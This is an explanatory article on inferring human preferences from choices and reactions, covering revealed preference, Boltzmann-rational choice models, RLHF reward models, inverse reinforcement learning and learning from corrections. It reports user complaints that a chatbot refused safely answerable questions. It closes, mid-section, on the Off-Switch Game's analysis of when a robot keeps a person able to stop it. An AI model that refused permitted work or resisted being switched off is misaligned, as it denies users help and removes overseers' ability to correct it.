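# Learning human preferences from choices and reactions, and how reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on it

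## What does it mean to learn preferences from behaviour?

Learning preferences from behaviour means working out what people want from what they do, and using the answer to decide how a system should act. The behaviour may be a purchase, a choice between two answers, a complaint, a correction or the closing of a window. Economists have inferred preferences from shopping and travel for most of a century. AI developers now do the same, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a language model into a chat assistant. Much of the evidence is negative, in that people show what they do not want by objecting to it, undoing it or going elsewhere, and developers can treat these acts as clues about what to avoid.

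### Preferences, rewards and policies

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), preferences are subjective, in that they belong to some person or group, and comparative, in that they always involve a second item. Calling something good or bad evaluates only that thing, so a user who calls a reply bad has not yet said what she would rank above it, which could be a shorter reply, a different reply or no reply at all.

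A reward function gives each behaviour a number, with higher numbers for more desirable behaviour. A policy is the rule or model that decides what a system does in each situation. In a chat assistant, the policy is the language model that writes the replies, and a reward function would score them. Training changes the policy until its replies get higher scores, so a mistake in the scoring affects the replies.

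People's preferences also can't always be represented by numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue one. No three numbers can be ordered this way, so any reward function for her will get at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

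### Choices and reactions

A reaction is anything a person does in response to a system's behaviour, whether or not she means it as feedback. A choice is narrower, because the person takes one option from a set, and an observer who knows the set also knows what she passed over. When a website shows two replies side by side and asks which is better, the observer knows both options. When a user closes the window halfway through a reply, the alternative might have been another assistant, a search engine or a break. Economists developed their methods for choices, so anyone who applies those methods to reactions has to guess what the options were.

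Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a rating, a thumbs-down or a choice between two replies. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a developer treats as a judgement even though the person didn't intend it as one, such as rephrasing a request or undoing an edit.

Stated preferences are the ones people report, while revealed preferences are the ones an observer infers from their choices. Someone may say that he wants short answers but pick the long one every time. The distinction isn't always clear, because reporting a preference is also something people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a researcher asks people what they prefer, their answers can be treated either as reports from people with privileged access to their own minds or as just more behaviour, on a par with everything else they do. A thumbs-down can be treated in both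 ways too. It carries some authority as a report, but as behaviour it needs explaining like any other act, and the explanation could be a slip of the thumb or irritation at accurate bad news.

### From shopping baskets to noisy choices

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in a 1938 article. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he worked out when one can tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change has left them better off.

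Suppose a shopper has 20 dollars a week. Bread costs 2 dollars and cheese costs 4, and she buys six loaves and two cheeses. Then bread rises to 3 dollars and cheese falls to 1. Her old basket still costs 20 dollars, but she now buys four loaves and eight cheeses. She chose the new basket when she could have had the old one, so the new prices have made her better off. If the prices then change back, the basket she prefers costs 40 dollars, so she returns to six loaves and two cheeses and is worse off. We can infer all this from her purchases, without asking her anything or measuring her pleasure. But if each basket had been unaffordable in the week when she bought the other, her purchases would not show which one she preferred.

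The argument holds only if her tastes stay the same and her choices are consistent. Economists state the second condition precisely as the weak axiom of revealed preference: if she picks one thing when another is available, she must never pick the other and reject the first when both are on offer. Sensible people break this rule. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. The visitor has now chosen going home over tea, but their taste for tea need not have changed. They learned something about the friend from the offer of cocaine, which an observer who recorded only what the visitor took and refused would miss.

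Samuelson originally proposed to define preference in terms of choice, not just infer it from choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and any reference to mental states. Economists have mostly not gone that far. Today they use the approach to derive a ranking from observed choices, or to test whether people's choices are consistent enough to yield a ranking.

The philosophical dispute over what a preference is remains open. Some economists hold that a preference is only a summary of a pattern of choices. Mentalists reply that preferences are states of mind, which lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. A pick between two sweets may show a taste fairly directly, but a student's choice of degree depends on what she thinks the degree will lead to. The dispute matters in practice to anyone who builds assistants. If preference is nothing more than choice, a user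 who leaves an assistant prefers leaving, and there is no further fact to get wrong. If preference is a ranking in her mind, she may have left because she wrongly believed that the assistant could not do what she needed. A developer who wants to improve the assistant, not just predict when users will leave, has to consider that possibility.

People are also inconsistent in more ordinary ways, so a theory that one stray purchase can refute is of little use with real data. Random utility models deal with this by allowing choices to be noisy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) traces these models to early work by L. L. Thurstone in 1927 and R. Duncan Luce in 1959. In the psychological interpretation of their models, choice is itself random, so the same person may choose differently when given the same options again.

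In the 1974 model of Daniel McFadden, who shared the 2000 economics prize for his work on such choices, each person takes the option that is best for her. Her choice is uncertain only to the analyst, who cannot see everything that matters to her. For example, two commuters of the same age and income can both travel by car, bus or subway, but one drives and the other takes the bus. McFadden splits the value of each option into a part common to everyone with the same observed characteristics and a part specific to the individual, which the analyst treats as random. The model then predicts what share of similar commuters will take the bus. The option with the highest common value attracts the most commuters, but not all of them.

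When choices are noisy, a single choice doesn't prove a ranking, but frequencies carry information. An option that nine in ten people pick is probably further ahead than one that six in ten pick. The source of the noise also matters, even when the totals are the same. Suppose people dislike some feature of an assistant in 30% of conversations. Everyone might dislike it three times in ten, depending on mood and task, or three people in ten might always dislike it. In the second case, an off switch would solve the problem.

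### Why developers want this evidence

Instead of learning preferences from behaviour, a developer could in principle list what the system must not do. That may be enough for a chess program or a thermostat. But nobody can write the full list for an assistant that answers any question from anybody, partly because there are too many situations to foresee and partly because the same words can be fine in one situation and wrong in another.

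According to OpenAI's product announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), users had complained that the previous version of ChatGPT's most-used model sometimes refused questions it could safely have answered, or sounded preachy. OpenAI conceded that the model's tone could feel "cringe", and cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." A rule against that phrase is much easier to write after somebody complains than to think of beforehand. It would also need exceptions, because the phrase is reasonable advice for a person who is panicking. OpenAI says that problems of tone and relevance do not always show up in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

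The company also used users' reports to test the new model. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the new model's rate of hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) was 22.5% lower with web access and 9.6% lower without. All of this comes from a company describing its own product. It is decent evidence that complaints revealed faults that tests had missed, but weaker evidence that users were happy with the fixes.

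Many requests have no right answer to test against. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives the example of two models that each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. A program cannot check which poem is better the way it can check a sum. Lambert says developers use preferences in such cases. He adds that judging is far easier than producing, since people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

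RLHF builds a training method on that ability. Developers show people two responses to the same request and ask which they prefer. These people are often raters recruited for the job, not the assistant's everyday users. The developers use many such judgements to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how much people would prefer any given response. They then train the assistant towards responses that the reward model scores highly, so they don't have to ask a person about every one. The reward model outputs a single number. Lambert points out that this number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length all at once, and that it is also influenced by the rater's culture and screen layout.

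### An assistant that always offers more

A chat assistant might end every reply with an offer of further help. In OpenAI's announcement, for example, the old and new models both answer a question about baseball and close with a sentence that begins "If you want, I can also". One user might complain about these offers, another might stop using the assistant, and a third might paste the replies into reports and delete the last line each time. Most users might say nothing. To learn preferences from this behaviour, the developer must decide what each response, including silence, shows about what users want.

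Even a complaint that names its target may not show what people would prefer instead. *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, a post by a daily user on OpenAI's community forum, says that the closing questions make conversation feel artificial. But it also grants that they may help less experienced users who do not know how to respond. The complaint therefore does not clearly support removing the questions for everybody. It is also compatible with asking them less often, or asking only newcomers.

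The user who left may have finished her project or balked at the price, so her leaving is weaker evidence about the offers. The user who deletes the last line gives more specific evidence, because he removes the offer itself. But he may delete it only because an offer of help doesn't belong in a report, and he may even accept some offers before cutting them. The developer also learns of the deletions only if the user edits inside the product.

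Some users are annoyed by a model's behaviour but never complain to the developer. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, a journalist admits being unable to ignore the offers, because walking away from the conversation feels like leaving a friend's message unanswered. The journalist switched off a setting for follow-up suggestions, which had no effect at first. Apart from that setting and the article, the developer would have had nothing to distinguish this person from any other customer who kept chatting. One journalist's account can't show how many silent users are annoyed.

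Suppose the assistant has a thousand users, of whom three object to its offers and 997 do nothing. A developer who takes silence for approval will count 997 users in favour and three against, while one who counts only the people who reacted will find nobody in favour. Contented users and mildly irritated ones both mostly say nothing, so to do better than either count, the developer needs some idea of how users would behave if they liked the offers and how they would behave if they did not.

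## How does a reaction become evidence about what a person wants?

A reaction is evidence of a preference if people with that preference would react that way more often than people without it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) sets out a general method for estimating how much more often. The paper is about robots, but the method doesn't require the system to have a body.

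Developers can treat every reaction as a choice, even when nobody asked the person to choose. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot can learn from her act much as if she had seen both outcomes and picked one. The developer has to specify which options she had, which behaviour of the system each option stands for, and how reliably people pick the better option. The robot can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to update its estimate of what she wants.

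### Options and what they stand for

The choice set, C, contains the options that the developer assumes the person had. Sometimes she saw them, but more often the developer has to supply them. If a user complains about the closing offer, the simplest choice set is complaining and saying nothing. Jeon and colleagues point out that unseen choice sets are both useful and risky. A person who shows a robot how to carry a cup has in effect chosen among all the ways of carrying it, and there are far more of these than anyone could have shown her. But nobody observes that set, so the developer may get it wrong and misjudge what she wants.

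A reward function scores the system's behaviour, so it can't directly score a complaint, which is something the user does. The grounding function, ψ (psi), therefore maps each of the user's options to the behaviour it favours. Here complaining maps to the reply without the offer, and saying nothing maps to the reply as it stands. In robotics the behaviour is usually a trajectory, ξ (xi), the full sequence of positions and movements.

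Some options fit many behaviours. If a person tells a robot to avoid the rug, every route that stays off the rug complies, and the usual grounding treats all of them as equally likely. The other options in the choice set help narrow down what she meant. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. Similarly, an assistant that stopped replying would obey a user who told it to stop asking questions, but a user who wanted that could have closed the window.

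### How often people pick the better option

Jeon and colleagues assume that the probability of picking an option rises exponentially with the reward of the behaviour it stands for:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The left-hand side is the probability that a person picks option c, given her reward function r and the choice set C. On the right, r(ψ(c)) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The sum Σ runs over every option c′ in the choice set, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β (beta) sets how reliably she picks the better option. If an option stands for several possible behaviours, their average reward replaces r(ψ(c)).

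Researchers call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used a formula of the same form for the energies of molecules. When there are two options, the probability that she picks the better one depends only on β and the gap between their rewards. If β is 2 and one option is better by 1, she picks it 88% of the time. If it is better by 0.5, she picks it 73% of the time. If β is 0, she picks at random, whatever the rewards. β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged.

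When β is very large, she practically never picks a worse option. The developer can then infer from her choice of c that r(ψ(c)) ≥ r(ψ(c′)) for every other option c′, and rule out any reward function that violates this inequality. This is close to how Samuelson reasoned about shoppers, and it is just as fragile, because one mistaken choice would permanently rule out the true reward function.

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann formula, one of many ways to model an unreliable chooser, by deriving it from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. If a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average, many patterns of choice could produce that shortfall. The Boltzmann formula gives the pattern with the greatest entropy, so it makes no further assumptions about how the person chooses. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller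 β.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the same formula from axioms. One of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the relative odds of two options stay the same whatever other options are available. A guest who would stay for tea, but goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, violates this axiom. So the derivations are a good reason for a developer who knows little about how people err to start with this formula, but they are not evidence that people err this way.

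### Revising beliefs about the reward

The formula runs from rewards to reactions, and the developer needs to go the other way. Bayes' rule reverses it:

P(r | c) = (1/Z) · P(c | r, C) · P(r)

P(r) is the prior, the probability the developer gave to reward function r before the reaction. P(c | r, C) is the Boltzmann probability of the reaction if r is correct. Z is the sum of P(c | r, C) · P(r) over all reward functions under consideration, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add to one. A reward function gains probability if it made the reaction more likely than its rivals did on average.

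Anyone can do this on paper with two candidate reward functions, but nobody can compute the full distribution when the reward function has millions of adjustable numbers. Developers instead approximate the distribution or look for the single reward function that makes the observed reactions most likely.

### What a complaint costs

Complaining takes effort, and the choice formula has no term for effort. Jeon and colleagues include the burden of giving feedback only where a robot decides what kind to ask for. A simple fix is to subtract the effort from the reward. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) define the utility of an action the same way in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, as the reward of what it achieves minus the effort it takes.

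Suppose the developer of the assistant with the closing offers considers two hypotheses about one user. The offer is worth −1 to her under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, meaning she doesn't care about it. A reply without the offer is worth 0 under both. The developer initially considers the hypotheses equally likely and sets β to 2. Complaining removes the offer, but the effort of complaining is worth −0.5 to the user.

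If hypothesis 1 is true, complaining leaves her with −0.5 and silence with −1. Complaining is better by 0.5, so she does it 73% of the time. If hypothesis 2 is true, complaining still leaves her with −0.5 but silence leaves her with 0, so she complains only 27% of the time. The prior is even, so it cancels out. After a complaint, the probability of hypothesis 1 is therefore 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 73%. After silence, it is 27%.

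Now suppose that the effort of complaining lowers its value to the user by 1.5, perhaps because she has to find and fill in a form. Even a user who minds the offer would usually do better to put up with it, so she complains only 27% of the time. A user who doesn't mind complains about 5% of the time. A complaint now raises the probability of hypothesis 1 to 85%, while silence lowers it only to 43%. The table adds a case where complaining takes no effort and one where it takes a lot.

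| Effort cost | Chance of complaint if she minds | Chance of complaint if she doesn't | Hypothesis 1 after a complaint | Hypothesis 1 after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 50% | 64% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 5% | 85% | 43% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.2% | 88% | 50% |

As complaining gets harder, everyone complains less, but the complaint rate falls faster among users who don't mind the offer. Each complaint is then stronger evidence, and silence is weaker evidence because nearly everybody is silent. With these numbers, though, a single complaint can never raise the probability of hypothesis 1 much above 88%, because a user who minds the offer by 1 is at most about 7.4 times as likely to complain as one who doesn't mind.

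Making it harder to complain can reduce what a developer learns on average, even though each complaint becomes more informative. When the effort of complaining is 0.5, the estimate moves by 23 points whether or not the user complains. When the effort is 1.5, a complaint moves the estimate by 35 points, but only about one user in six complains, and silence moves it by 7. The average movement is therefore about half as large.

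In the top row of the table, where complaining takes no effort, the model predicts that a user who doesn't care will complain half the time, because it gives equally good options equal probability. This is a weakness, since real people who don't care mostly do nothing. To describe them, the "effort" has to include noticing the offer and thinking it worth mentioning, as well as typing.

Babies seem to treat effort as a sign of preference. Liu and colleagues showed 80 ten-month-olds an animated character that reached two others by jumping barriers, climbing ramps or leaping gaps. The character would make a small effort but not a medium one to reach one of them, and a medium effort but not a large one to reach the other. It reached both equally often, so counting visits would not have revealed a preference. When both were then equally easy to reach, the infants looked longer if the character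 went to the one it had worked less hard for (27 seconds on average, against 22), which the researchers interpret as surprise. Liu and colleagues also describe a person who reaches for an apple although she would prefer a banana, just not enough to go out and buy one. Someone who watched her eat the apple wouldn't learn that she preferred the banana, just as a developer doesn't learn about a problem from a user who finds the complaint form too much trouble. The experiment shows that observers make this inference very early in life, but not that the formula describes the people they observe.

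A developer also has to know how much effort it takes to complain, which is hard to estimate. Suppose again that three users in a thousand complain. An effort of about 2.9 would produce that rate if nobody minds the offers, and so would an effort of about 3.9 if everybody minds them by 1. The developer can't distinguish these cases using the number of complaints alone, and would need a separate measure of how much trouble people will go to, such as how often they report a fault that everyone agrees is a fault.

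Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct if they are independent given the reward function. Suppose a user says nothing in ten conversations, each with a complaint cost of 1.5. Multiplying lowers the probability of hypothesis 1 from 50% to about 7%. But if she stays silent because she decided in the first conversation that nobody reads complaints, her ten silences have a single cause and should count for little more than one.

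The developer's guess at β also matters. With a complaint cost of 0.5 and a β of 10 instead of 2, a single complaint would raise the probability of hypothesis 1 to 99%. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested wrong guesses in small simulated worlds, varying both the demonstrator's skill, from random to expert, and the β that the learner assumed. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's reliability seemed better than overestimating it. This makes sense because overestimating β leads the developer to mistake slips for firm preferences, whereas underestimating it makes learning too slow.

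Most methods use one fixed β for all feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β for feedback that is likely to be unreliable, so that that feedback counts for less.

### Comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and stops

In a comparison, a person sees two trajectories and picks one. The choice set is {ξ₁, ξ₂}, each option stands for itself, and the formula becomes:

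P(ξ₁ | r, C) = exp(β · r(ξ₁)) / (exp(β · r(ξ₁)) + exp(β · r(ξ₂)))

This two-option case is the Bradley-Terry model, which RLHF uses to learn from pairs of replies. Jeon and colleagues illustrate learning from comparisons with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. The possible reward functions differ in how much weight they put on staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. If a person prefers a route around the rug to one across it, the robot can discard the reward functions that favour walking on the rug. It learns nothing about how much the person values reaching the goal, because both routes end there.

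A demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done, so the sum in the formula runs over all possible trajectories. If she walks around the rug to the goal, she has also rejected every route that stops short of it. The robot can rule out reward functions that make the goal bad, as well as those that favour the rug.

For a correction, the choice set and the grounding both take some work to define. Suppose a robot arm is following a path ξ_R and a person pushes it aside. The choice set contains all the pushes she could have made, which vary in direction and size. Her push, Δq, changes the arm's position at only one moment. Jeon and colleagues ground it with the formula ψ(Δq) = ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq, where the matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push over the moments before and after, so that the whole path bends smoothly. A developer who learns from edits to text must also decide how far a change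 should spread. When a user deletes an offer in the last line of a reply, the deletion could stand for replies without that particular offer or for replies without any offer.

Switching a system off looks like a very thin signal, but it fits the same scheme. The choice set is {off, do nothing}. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete. Switching it off at time t stands for the same trajectory up to t, after which the robot stays where it is, and we can call this ξ_halted. The probability of a stop is then:

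P(off | r, C) = exp(β · r(ξ_halted)) / (exp(β · r(ξ_halted)) + exp(β · r(ξ_R)))

When a person stops a robot, the stop is therefore evidence that she considered the rest of its trajectory worse than standing still. The robot can't identify what she prevented without a record of what it was about to do. Similarly, when a user halts an assistant's reply halfway, this suggests that she preferred half the reply to all of it.

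Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared how far these kinds of feedback narrow down the possible reward functions. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations narrowed them most and stops least, because a stop concerns only what would have happened later on that one trajectory. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones, while a demonstration shows only what is best from a given starting point. Jeon and colleagues similarly found in simulations that demonstrations were most useful early on and comparisons were better for fine-tuning.

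Stops can also do better than this ranking suggests. In a simulated world with lava, Larian and colleagues found that stops taught the learner more than comparisons when the feedback was picked at random. Lava mattered most in that world, and the stops came just before the robot entered it, while two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. People may also be most likely to interrupt when something is about to go badly wrong. But the simulated teachers in this study never made mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that the most valuable kind of feedback depends on β, so the order could change with real people.

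When a system accepts several kinds of feedback, a person's choice among them is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues call it the meta-choice. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to nudge it or tell it what to do, which suggests that a small correction would not have been enough. A user who deletes the offer by hand has chosen not to complain about it, though perhaps only because deleting is quicker.

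### Why a punishment needs an alternative

People don't give praise and punishment on a fixed scale, so recording praise as +1 and punishment as −1, then training a system to maximize the total, can misrepresent what they want. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog. The same mediocre step received an average of +9.8 from trainers whose dog had previously behaved badly and −18.3 from trainers whose dog had been mediocre all along.

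Jeon and colleagues therefore treat praise and punishment as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. Praise stands for the actual trajectory, ξ_R, and punishment for the expected one, ξ_expected:

P(punish | r, C) = exp(β · r(ξ_expected)) / (exp(β · r(ξ_R)) + exp(β · r(ξ_expected)))

A punishment means that the behaviour was worse than the trajectory the person expected, and the developer has to specify that trajectory to use the formula. The person may only have imagined it.

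What the developer can learn from a reaction depends on the reply the user expected instead. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-down to a reply that contains a factual error and ends with an offer. With the same two hypotheses as before, β at 2 and no effort cost, her thumbs-down raises the probability of hypothesis 1 from 50% to 64% if she expected the same reply without the offer. If she expected the same reply with the error corrected and the offer still there, the offer is in both replies and cancels out, so hypothesis 1 stays at 50% and the thumbs-down is evidence only about accuracy.

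The method cannot determine what she expected. A developer might ask her, or might assume that she expected the system's usual behaviour or the best reply it could have given. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends the same scheme to numerical ratings, where the choice set is the scores she could have given. If she gives a low score, it is again unclear what she was comparing the reply with.

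### Learning from a whole course of behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a whole course of behaviour as evidence, rather than the single acts discussed so far. It starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it. Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the inverse problem in 1964. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its present form in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which presented three algorithms for solving it.

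In the Bayesian version, as *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents it, the probability of a record of behaviour D is a product of Boltzmann terms:

P(D | r) = Π exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b))

The record consists of pairs, each containing a situation s and the action a that the person took in it. The product Π has one term for each pair, and the sum Σ runs over all the actions b that she could have taken in that situation. Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a now and acts as well as possible from then on. Q depends on r, and it is the main difference from the earlier formula because it includes the rewards that an action leads to later.

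The difference matters when users go to some trouble. Suppose a user searches the menus for a setting that turns off the closing offers, which takes 3 units of effort. A developer who looks at that conversation alone would infer that she dislikes the offer by at least 3 units. But if she expects to have one conversation with the assistant every day, a dislike of 1 unit per conversation adds up to 3 in three days, enough to justify the effort. The one-step reading would exaggerate her dislike, and the error would grow with the number of conversations she expected to have.

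Economists use a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields derived the same choice probabilities in different ways. In the economic version, the randomness comes from factors the analyst can't see, as in McFadden's model of commuters.

Rawat and Rust contrast both approaches with imitation, where a system copies what people do in each situation without inferring why. Imitation needs no assumption that people choose well, but it gives little guidance in situations unlike those on record. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, so little past behaviour shows what Danes would do under a low tax. Economists used behaviour under the high tax to estimate what Danish car owners want, and used those estimates to predict their choices under other tax rates.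 An assistant that copied a user's habit of deleting the last line would likewise have little guidance when a reply ended in a warning instead of an offer.

The largest published application is in route planning. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Google researchers trained a reward function with 360 million parameters on 110 million trips. They treated each road segment as a situation, each turn as an action and each trip as a demonstration. Nobody asked the travellers how they weighed time against hills, safety or scenery. The researchers compared the resulting routes with those from a planner that picked the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The share of recommended driving routes that exactly matched the traveller's own rose from about 43% to about 50%, a relative gain of 16%. For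 mopeds and other two-wheelers, the relative gain was 24%.

This is good evidence that the method can predict behaviour at scale, but weaker evidence that it found what people want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Travellers drove through anyway, so training gave that stretch a large positive reward. This improved the routes, but the reward corrected a mistake in the map and did not measure a preference. The researchers concede that some of the learned rewards will not reflect travellers' true preferences. The travellers were also using the app's navigation during these trips, so some may have followed a suggested route they would not have picked for themselves.

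Researchers now apply the method to language models too. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learned a reward function from expert-written responses alone, by training a small network to distinguish those responses from the model's own. Using that reward to choose among responses or to train the model further improved the results.

The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell had already identified, is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For instance, a reward function that assigns zero to everything makes any behaviour optimal. The Boltzmann model rules out that case because it predicts that a person with no preferences would act at random. But Larian and colleagues proved that even unlimited, error-free feedback from one environment can leave other ambiguities unresolved if that environment never presents the relevant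 contrast. If an assistant's long replies always end with an offer and its short ones never do, the developer can't tell from any number of complaints whether users dislike the offers or the length. To find out, the developer has to try some long replies without an offer.

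## What do complaints, interruptions, avoidance and silence each show?

A negative reaction usually doesn't show what would have been right, and how much this matters depends on the number of alternatives. Suppose a virtual dog can run in four directions, one of them correct, and its trainer never makes a mistake. If she praises a move, that direction is the correct one. If she punishes it, three directions remain, and each one's chance of being correct rises only from 25% to 33%. With just two directions, punishment would be as informative as praise. A chat assistant can give a practically unlimited number of replies, so ruling one out hardly narrows the search.

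A complaint in words can be more informative, since the user may name the fault or ask for a particular remedy. Developers search chat logs for such complaints. Most other reactions are wordless. They vary in how precisely they identify the bad behaviour, and a few also indicate a better one.

### Punishment

The simplest wordless objection is a deliberate key press. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a method in which a trainer watches a system act and presses one key for praise and another for punishment. The system learns to predict the feedback each action would earn in each situation, and takes the action with the most positive predicted feedback. After each key press, it moves its prediction towards the actual feedback. It doesn't plan for future praise, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer already considers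 an action's long-term effects when she judges it.

TAMER finds alternatives by elimination. When a trainer keeps punishing an action, the action's predicted score drops until another action scores higher, and the system tries that one. The trainer has to keep punishing wrong actions until the system tries the right one. Knox and Stone point out that this isn't enough when the trainer doesn't know the value of some actions.

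Nine people used TAMER to train a program to play Tetris. After each trainer had done two practice runs, the program was clearing an average of 66 lines a game by the third game. An earlier method that learned without a trainer needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program further.

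MacGlashan and colleagues, whose virtual-dog trainers praised or punished the same step depending on what they expected, designed a method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to learn from such feedback. They treat the feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is again the total reward to expect from action a in situation s, but now assuming the system then continues its current behaviour instead of acting as well as possible. V(s) is the total to expect if it follows its current behaviour from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 and earns praise while the system nearly always takes the worst action, but its advantage falls to about −1 and it earns punishment once the system nearly always takes the best one.

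COACH uses the feedback, f, to change the policy's adjustable numbers, θ (theta), directly:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The policy takes action a in situation s with probability π(s, a). The gradient, ∇π(s, a), is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that makes that action more likely, and α sets the size of the change. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, and punishment moves them the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions getting more feedback. Because the probabilities must add up to one, punishing an action makes others more likely, even though the trainer hasn't indicated which of them should be.

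In a test on a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the simpler ones but tended to forget them. In one demonstration, the robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay still with many quick rewards, which TAMER added up to a high score. Later the robot stayed still with both objects in view, as it should, and the trainer rewarded it once. That single reward was much lower than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered the score for staying still, and the robot drove off. COACH avoids this because any reward makes the action more likely. The trainer was one of the researchers, though, so the test shows what someone who understands the method can do with it.

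*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to learn from raw pixels in Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that the original COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was built for. They proved that a modified version converges under all three.

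### Interruptions and takeovers

A person who stops a robot shows only that halting was better than carrying on, but one who takes hold of its arm and guides it elsewhere also shows where it should have gone. Such takeovers are attractive as training data because, unlike most objections, they show the better option.

Methods that learn from takeovers usually assume that people step in only when the robot is about to make a mistake, and that they can tell when it is. Some methods also count every moment without an intervention as approval. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these assumptions with 60 people. Each person watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. The participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it followed a fixed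 plan. Without corrections, the plan would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the rest.

People supervising the poor robot failed to correct 11% of the placements that were going to fail, compared with 3% for the good robot. With 48 such placements per person, a developer who counted every uncorrected trial as approved would record about five failures per person as successes. People also needlessly corrected 10% of the good robot's placements that would have succeeded, compared with 2% of the poor robot's. They stepped in sooner with the good robot, unless its movements were deliberately misleading. It typically had about 15% of its path left when they stepped in, compared with 4% or 5% for the poor robot.

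The researchers had predicted the reverse because they thought people would trust the good robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people expect more of a good robot and are more lenient with a poor one. If so, a takeover reflects the supervisor's expectations as well as the robot's mistake, much as a punishment does. Wang and colleagues had only ten people in each version of the experiment, but the difference in missed corrections was large.

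A robot can learn from being stopped only if it leaves people able to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses when a robot has reason to leave them that ability. In the game, a robot is considering an action that affects a person. The person knows the action's value to her, U, but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to allow the action or press the off switch.

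Suppose the robot thinks that the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 6. More generally, when the person always chooses correctly:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

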